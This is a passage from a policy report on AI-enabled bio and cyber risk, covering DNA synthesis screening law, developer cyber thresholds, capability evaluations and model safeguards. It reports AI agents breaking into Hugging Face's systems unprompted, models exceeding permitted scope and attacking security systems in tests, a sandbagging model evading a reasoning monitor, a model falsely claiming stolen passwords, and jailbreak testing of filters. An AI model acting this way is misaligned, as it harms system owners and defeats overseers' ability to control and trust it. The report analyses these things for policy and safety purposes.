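| Length of sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on the buyer at the time of sale | Machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
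| Reports to the authorities | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The largest change is in who decides whether screening works. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 framework allowed suppliers to use commercial, open-source or in-house software, applying standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where these existed. President Biden had directed NIST to develop such standards in his 2023 order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before NIST had finished. A supplier could therefore declare its own screening adequate with little outside evidence.

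NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for the standards, the list of sequences of concern, and the algorithm that identifies them. NIST will also send test orders to see whether suppliers and screening software respond correctly. Different companies should then treat the same order more alike than they do now. But with central control, a mistake in NIST's list or algorithm could affect every certified supplier.

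Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so no outside company sees the order. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must get authorisation from a verified screener for each job, with limited exceptions for offline work. The rule does not cover machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back but does not require this, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

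Researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases that individual laboratories now make for themselves.

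The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and comes fully into force in October 2027. NIST has much to do before then, and its duties depend on whether funding is available. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress but that it was uncertain whether the money would arrive. A bill, H.R. 3029, would direct NIST to develop screening standards and, according to BillTrack50, authorise $5 million a year for the work from 2027 to 2031. The bill has passed the House and reached the Senate on 21 July. Even if it becomes law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

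### Buyers outside the policy

NSTM-6 applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do no screening. Under NSTM-6, officials should implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it includes no means of enforcing this.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Whether the policy also protects against private buyers depends on how suppliers respond. A supplier with many university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to accept the expense. An attacker could seek out a supplier that doesn't screen, so the share of orders that companies screen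 probably overstates the protection.

Congress could close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including resellers and foreign firms. Its main provisions are:

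- Suppliers would have to screen for a government list of sequences of concern and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy.
- The government would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. Those that failed would have a period of grace in which to correct the problem.
- A confidential system would let suppliers check for suspicious patterns that no single company could see.
- Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organisation.
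- The Commerce Department would have to review the rules at least every two years.

In the House, H.R. 10197 has a similar purpose. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that the bill has backing from members of both parties, and that its sponsors introduced it on 31 August and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to combine them. It wants the final law to authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, and to cover sales to foreign as well as American customers. S. 3741 as introduced would not cover a company that sold only abroad.

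A law would also be harder to reverse. The 2024 framework lost its basis within days of its starting date because one president's order replaced another's, and a future administration could revise NSTM-6 in the same way. But neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

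Some of the strongest support has come from AI developers. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 and reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, former national security officials and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

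The AI companies would benefit from a mandate because better screening would reduce the harm that their models could contribute to, and another industry would pay most of the expense. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence that a mandate is practical than those of the DNA manufacturers, who would have to comply. The manufacturers also have a commercial motive, since a universal rule would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. The letter still shows that the AI companies' leaders think DNA screening matters, although their thresholds leave it out.

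### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published its screening guidance in October 2024. It asks suppliers to screen orders and customers much as the American guidance does, and to have customers update their details every 18 months. Customers should assess the risks of some sequences themselves, and both suppliers and customers should keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years. The guidance also covers benchtop synthesis machines. It is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that it is not backed by anything comparable to the American funding condition.

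The European Commission has proposed stronger controls in its Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025. The Act would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, verify customers who want sequences of concern and report suspicious transactions. Benchtop synthesis machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Unlike NSTM-6, the Act would apply regardless of who funds the research. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

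New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory and create offences for suppliers that do not comply. The bill has stalled because the governing parties disagree over its separate provisions on genetically modified organisms. Screening attracted little of the opposition.

Most other countries have no rules on screening. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which had screening that outsiders could identify from public information. This count may understate how much screening happens, because some of the other companies may screen without announcing it, and the 69 include large firms that handle far more orders than a typical supplier. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, largely because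 few governments there had clear rules.

American buyers may have some influence over foreign suppliers of synthetic DNA. The United States accounts for 30% to 40% of purchases, and a foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded researchers must meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would also apply American standards to their other customers, which they would have no duty to do. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its procedure.

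Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The survey's figure was 69 suppliers, under a tenth of the total, so the first goal may be far off.

### Screening sequences designed by AI

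Screening software mainly looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools can propose new proteins that may function like a natural one but have a less similar sequence. A company could therefore follow the rules and still miss a dangerous order. New molecules create the same problem for lists of controlled chemicals.

In the best-known computer-based study, published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that several screening programs did not reliably detect the results. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on fixes, which greatly improved detection, especially of the designs most likely to work. Major suppliers updated their screening in response. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could only predict whether a given design would work.

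Zakaria and colleagues report that in a later test of the updated software, performance still varied between programs and some weaknesses remained, so the repairs only reduced the problem. The two results are a good argument for repeated testing by a body such as NIST, because a program that passes this year may perform worse against next year's design tools. They also support keeping some details confidential, since a full account of what each program missed would help attackers as much as developers.

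One possible long-term answer is to judge a sequence by what it would do instead of what it resembles. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, recommends using AI in screening for this reason, and predicts that current lists will miss AI-generated agents increasingly often. Mehta and Hopkins argue that standards based on what software can detect will last longer than fixed lists, and report encouraging results from NIST's early work on such standards. S. 3741 would not fund any particular method, but it would require NIST to develop prototype models that predict function from sequence.

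In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably tell from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. AI has since become much better at predicting protein structure, but a protein's effect also depends on the organism that carries it and the host that organism infects. A program that flagged all uncertain cases would overwhelm the experts who review them, so for some time screening by function will probably supplement the lists rather than replace them.

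As with new chemicals, this weakness matters mostly for skilled attackers, because a novice who follows a published sequence would order something the existing lists already cover. Governments and developers are considering separate limits on the design tools, and the safeguards on general-purpose models may also block some design requests.

### Cost, privacy and delay

Screening adds little expense when the software clears an order, but an expert has to review any order it flags. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily while the cost of expert time has not, so this review accounts for a growing share of the price. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed to drop human review and rely on an automated check against a preselected list that they would keep updating. Critics argued that this would be faster and cheaper but less effective than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers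 abandoned the plan within months.

Companies that skip screening can charge less and deliver sooner. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because careful suppliers pay for a protection that benefits everyone and that a careless competitor can weaken. They cite cost-benefit studies for Britain and the European Union that found the likely benefits of screening exceed its costs. Such studies must put a value on preventing a very rare disaster, so their results depend heavily on how likely the researchers think one is. The free-rider argument is a stronger reason for a compulsory rule, since it holds even if the risk is fairly small.

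A mandate could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford specialist staff. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established firms might shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. Free software reduces this danger. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers an open-source program, and the SecureDNA project offers another at no charge. With either program, someone still has to investigate doubtful customers.

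Privacy is a concern because an order can reveal what a company is developing long before it applies for a patent. SecureDNA encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them, which protects the customer's secrets and prevents anyone from extracting the list. S. 3741 would exempt customers' information from public records requests. NSTM-6 adds to the privacy concern because screening services will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. NIST has yet to standardise the procedures that will determine how often a legitimate researcher's order reaches the police.

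The main burdens on researchers are delay and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supports NSTM-6, told *Science* that it would create an enormous amount of work for university biosafety officers. Many of these institutions must also set up review committees and annual training under the July policy on dangerous research. Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

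To limit the burden, S. 3741 would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and allow faster review for universities and other institutions with a good record. The exemption seems to carry little risk. Faster review would spare many researchers a delay, but suppliers would then depend on each institution to know what its staff were ordering and why.

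## Cyber misuse, where there is no substance to control

Cyberattackers do not have to order anything from a supplier who could refuse them. Their tools are programs, many of them free, and requiring a licence would mainly burden the security staff who use the same programs to test their networks.

The nearest equivalent to a precursor is a software flaw, which many serious attacks depend on. The most valuable kind is a *zero-day*, which the software's maker does not yet know about, and brokers have offered more than $1 million for some. But a government cannot lock up a flaw, because it exists in every copy of the program and several people can discover it independently. An *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, is no easier to confine, because anyone who has it can copy it.

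In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. It used an exploit that hackers had posted online a month earlier. According to Microsoft, they had stolen it from the US National Security Agency. An inventory check would not have revealed the theft, because the agency still had its copy. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in a March update that protected computers from the attack, but many owners had not installed it.

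Cyber defenders have no dangerous substance to keep from attackers, so their main form of control is repairing the flaws that attackers could exploit. This makes AI help harder to judge, because finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to exploit it or repair it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that an ability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice, so a threshold can go out of date even if the models do not change.

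### Cyber thresholds

By early 2026 the six developers in the Forum's survey had settled on two concerns. One is that a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is that an AI system could carry out a whole attack by itself, which would let one person attack many targets at once. Nearly all of the developers also treat the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign.

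| Threshold | What the model could do | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal | A halt to development until the company has set safeguard standards |
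| Google, critical | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with no generative AI | A safety case, a review of the remaining risk and protection of the weights |
| Meta, intrusion | Contribute substantially to a disastrous breach of an organisation with typical security, at much less cost or in much less time | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" |
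| Meta, flaws | Find and exploit flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find | The same |
| Meta, fraud | Greatly expand scams and extortion, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The same |

OpenAI released its first model rated High for cyber in February 2026, and by September it had rated one Critical. Google's framework has a lower "tracked" level for weapons but not for cyber, so it requires no cyber safeguards until a model reaches the severe level.

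When a model crosses Google's cyber threshold, the company recommends the same protection for its weights as it does for chemical and biological misuse, but for a different reason. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects automated cyber defence and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage from a theft. It therefore judges that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. That argument depends on defenders having good tools and using them by the time a thief has the model.

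Meta has lowered its threshold for intrusions. In January 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the threshold required a model to automate the whole breach of a corporate network that followed best practice. Under the current text, a model need only contribute substantially to a breach, and the victim's security need only be typical for its kind. The new threshold is closer to ordinary attacks, since most organisations fall short of best practice. Meta is also the only one of the six with a threshold for fraud.

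Anthropic has been less definite about cyber. The Forum lists Anthropic's January 2026 threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but the policy then in force treated this as a capability to investigate. Anthropic committed to consult experts and consider limiting access, but it did not attach a required set of safeguards, although it had done so for biology. In practice, the company reports cyber results for its major models and lets only approved organisations use Claude Mythos. This approach is easy to adapt to new evidence, but outsiders have no fixed standard for checking the company's decisions.

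The Forum identifies several gaps in these thresholds. Developers have not agreed on what counts as "state of the art" security, so a "hardened" target may mean different things in different frameworks. The frameworks also concentrate on unskilled attackers and mostly leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, which could do the greatest harm. It is also unclear how to count small amounts of help given to many attackers. If a model made 10,000 petty criminals slightly more effective, the total damage could be large even though no single attack came near a developer's threshold for catastrophic harm.

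### Set challenges and simulated networks

The cheapest practical test is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to verify. Scores on such challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for another OpenAI model that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. Less than a year later, the company had retired its set of challenges, which had become too easy for the newest models.

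High scores on these challenges can overstate a model's ability to carry out real attacks. Solutions to some of the challenges are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Each challenge is also known to contain something to find, which a real attacker can't assume about a target.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the results for the expert level in the institute's advanced set: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

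The institute also estimates the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, it was 16 minutes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. It had capped how much text a model could read and write on each task, and acknowledges that its figures understate what the models can do. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend. It was unclear whether this was the start of a new trend or a single jump.

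Short tasks do not show whether a model can sustain a long operation, so the institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. One imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and only Mythos Preview had completed it before. At that point no model had completed a second range, which imitates an industrial control system. A newer version of Claude Mythos later cleared all the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

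An attacker can run a model repeatedly, so even two successes in ten can matter. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 89%. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the security staff. Ranges usually have no staff to alert, which the Forum counts among their main weaknesses.

### Flaws in real software

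In the most realistic tests, a model tries to find flaws in products that people use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this kind alongside more artificial ones. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, ran three more sets of tests. Both companies compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
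|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal in current software or hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long, multi-stage operation (average success) | 27% | 59% |
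| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Avoid detection (average success) | 51% | 52% |

The improvement was large in almost every area except evasion. The smaller improvement in evasion matters because an attacker who breaks in but soon sets off an alarm may achieve little. But the evasion tasks are only part of a set of 22, so they are weak evidence that detection will remain an obstacle.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* divides the FrontierCyber results by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the designers evidently could not predict well what a model would find difficult. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack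 on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's own experts reached a stronger conclusion after giving Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and supervising it without offering any ideas. Up to 64 copies of Astra could work together. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unreported flaws, and OpenAI informed the software's maintainers.

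OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time and computing power. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and its published evidence is mainly two successful attacks on such systems and an outside test that produced none. The company withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks, which is sensible while others may still be vulnerable, so readers have to take "many" partly on trust. If the rating was too high, the result would mostly be that OpenAI spent money and time on stricter safeguards than it needed.

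A model's familiarity with old flaws can also distort these results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on that version, and also discovered two zero-days.

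A model might also hide its ability. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without revealing this in its reasoning, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch this behaviour if Astra ever tried it unprompted.

Anthropic's results are similar in direction. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the card.

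In most of these tests the model works alone, so they do not measure uplift. This is less of a weakness than in biology, because a model that can carry out a whole attack does not need a skilled user. But the tests do not show how much a model would help a beginner, which is the first of the developers' two concerns. In 2024, in one of the few published trials, Meta asked 62 of its staff to attempt hacking exercises with and without a model and found no significant improvement. Models have changed so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

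### What existing law can reach

Computer-crime law applies to the attacker. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make it a crime to enter a computer without permission, whatever tools the intruder used. Britain also punishes people who supply a hacking tool if they intend it to be used for such a crime or believe it is likely to be. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires them to outlaw similar conduct and help with one another's investigations.

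Computer misuse laws deter people whom the police can identify and arrest. Many attackers work from countries that will not extradite them, and some work for those countries' governments. The laws also depend on permission. Breaking into a network is ordinary security work if the owner has agreed and a crime if not, and an AI model usually has no evidence of that agreement except the user's claim. Most of the offences also require a person to act intentionally, which makes them hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

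Export rules apply to some of the sellers. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on products specially designed to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and on some related technology, but not on the intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that a literal reading would require a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw. The members exempted disclosure and incident response in 2017, and the American version of the rules took effect in 2022.

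The rules can hinder a company that sells spying tools to a foreign government. They do little about free tools, because published software is generally exempt. They also don't bind China, which is not a member. A general-purpose AI model is hard to describe as "specially designed" for intrusion, however well it performs on the tests above.

Coordinated disclosure deals with the flaw instead of the attacker. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and agrees to keep it secret for a period, often 90 days, while the maker prepares a fix. OpenAI and Irregular both did this with the flaws that Astra found. The practice depends on goodwill, since most countries don't require people who find flaws to report them. The US government decides case by case whether to disclose the flaws it finds or keep them for its own operations. Disclosure also depends on maintainers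 having time to read the reports. In January 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, stopped paying for reports after receiving a flood of worthless ones written with AI.

Until recently, few laws required software makers to fix flaws in their products. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires this for most hardware and software sold there. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must not ship products with known exploitable flaws and must provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

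Of these controls, the Act is the most like the licensing of a chemical plant, because it places a continuing duty on an identifiable company before any attack occurs. But products on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, and volunteers who give their software away are also exempt. The Act also cannot make customers install updates, though it requires automatic updates by default where suitable. The United States has no equivalent law for software in general.

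Incident reporting happens after an attack and mainly helps the next potential victim. The EU's NIS2 Directive gives organisations such as hospitals and power companies 24 hours to send a first warning of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A 2022 US law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting serious incidents at critical infrastructure, but it depends on detailed rules that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, failed to finish by the October 2025 deadline. California instead requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's governance framework includes a procedure for external reporting.

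Victims of cyberattacks can seldom tell whether the attacker used AI, because they see only the effects on their own networks. AI developers can see what users asked their models to do, but often cannot see whether an attack worked. Nobody routinely combines the two sets of information, which is one reason AI's effect on the total number of attacks remains uncertain.

### Attacks that used AI

The best-documented cases come from AI developers who found misuse in their own customers' accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand payment for not publishing it. The agent did work that would previously have needed a team.

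That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes that slowed the operation, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

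In the first case AI increased what one person could do, and in the second it saved labour for a group that already had skill and money. The developers' thresholds focus much more on the first kind of attacker. The cases are a biased sample, because a developer can detect misuse only on its own service. Attackers who run an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on their own computers do not appear in its reports.

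In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without any user asking them to. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models.

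OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the incident to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Better training may therefore reduce the problem, although the tests cover only one kind of situation.

Other developers' models have also exceeded their permitted scope. OpenAI reports that models did so 19 times in an AI Security Institute evaluation that began in July. Two of the cases involved Sol, the rest involved another company's models, and all took place inside simulated networks. Partly because of such disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

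### Whether repairs outpace attacks

If AI helps both attackers and defenders, its effect on risk depends on timing. Suppose a company releases an update that fixes a security flaw. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw and a typical customer installs the update in 20, that customer is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the customer's to ten, the customer is exposed for eight days, even though both sides are faster. Timing matters even more for zero-days, because no update exists until a defender also finds the flaw.

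There is good evidence that AI can speed up the first part of the defenders' work. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A year later, after its successful attacks on the browser and the operating system, Astra wrote reports and repairs for the flaws it had used. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* adds that selected customers used a specialised cyber model to speed up their defensive work, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

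Defenders also have some advantages. They have lawful access to the source code and can search it for flaws before release. One repair can protect every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker must still break into each victim's systems. Irregular's results suggest that the strongest defences still hold, at least against the effort it applied.

The evidence on the attackers' side is mostly about speed and cost. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows it could turn every known flaw in the set into a working attack, even if it relied partly on memory. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

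Installing patches is often the slowest part of defence, and the part AI has improved least. A hospital may have to take equipment out of service and test it before applying a patch, and some industrial machines run for decades on software that nobody maintains. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it exploited. Finding flaws faster does not help organisations that are slow to install patches much, and it may harm them, because attackers can learn of a flaw from its published patch.

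Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. The length of that head start depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up, because its maker cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model and the most capable open-weight one at the time, and found that it trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. An earlier measurement had put the gap at six to ten months. Large software companies can find and repair many flaws in that time, but much of the equipment in hospitals and factories will not receive the repairs before open-weight models catch up.

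## Controls placed on the model itself

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check every question and answer, and can close an account at once. A chemical supplier can refuse a sale but seldom sees what a customer does with the product, and no licensing office has as much control over a substance after it is sold. But governments issue chemical licences and can prosecute buyers who lie, while the company that sells a model sets most of the rules for using it.

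Once a model crosses the non-novel weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model does not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Filters, monitoring and vetting are meant to control use, and computer security is meant to prevent theft.

### Filters and what developers report about them

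The main filter is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads the exchange as it happens and stops the main model if a question or answer looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules for what to allow and block, then trains the classifier on examples based on those rules.

Many requests are ambiguous because legitimate research can also involve dangerous germs and toxins. A scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the filter is still likely to reach only harmless material.

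This margin produces many false alarms because real attempts are rare. Suppose one session in a million involves a serious attempt to cause harm, and a filter catches 99% of those but also stops 5% of harmless sessions. In ten million sessions, it would catch nearly all of the ten real attempts and stop about half a million harmless sessions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and users saw a notice when it did.

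That percentage measures inconvenience. Developers cannot directly count the dangerous requests that get through, so they report how hard testers found it to beat the filters. A *jailbreak* is a way past a model's safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Outside participants in a reward scheme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

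If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, a thousand hours without one is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one every 330 hours or so, which is about eight weeks' work for one person. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but it wants to make each one slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop attackers before they use it on a large scale.

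In Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. But the testers did not try to evade the filters, and they had switched off the fallback to Opus 4.8. An ordinary user would have received whatever help Opus was able and willing to give. The result is therefore good evidence about the filters but weaker evidence about the whole product.

### Monitoring accounts and protecting the weights

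Besides filtering each exchange as it happens, developers can monitor use for patterns over time. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their service, or ban them. For its most capable models, Anthropic also keeps customers' questions and the models' answers for 30 days by default, to investigate attacks that are visible only across many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person reads it.

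DNA suppliers certified under the new American policy must keep their records for at least eight years. An investigator who traced an attack a year later could find the DNA order, but probably not the conversation with the model. Keeping conversations longer would help the investigator, but it would also put a great deal of private and commercial information at risk.

Even 30 days is too long for some businesses, such as those with confidential client data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing may keep that agreement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers with relatively few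 filters may therefore also leave the fewest records.

These controls offer no protection if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters. As with a stolen exploit, the owner might not notice the theft. For the non-novel threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over outside applications and software updates. When it activated its current protections in May 2025, it also limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are very large, so the limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

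### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Vetted customers get Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with some of the cybersecurity and biology filters relaxed. This is *trusted access*, which gives vetted users abilities that are blocked for everyone else.

A biology student who asks Fable 5.2 how vaccines work should get an ordinary answer. A virologist whose research question could also help a weapons programme will usually get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 5. If the Life Sciences Verification Program approves the virologist's application, Mythos can answer the same question. This exemption covers only the life sciences, so the cyber filters would still apply to a request to break into a network. *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's products.

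Security teams apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides it into three tiers so that teams can request just the access their work requires. For everyone else, Fable 5 blocked searches for software flaws, while Fable 5.1 allowed them but still diverted requests to write exploits.

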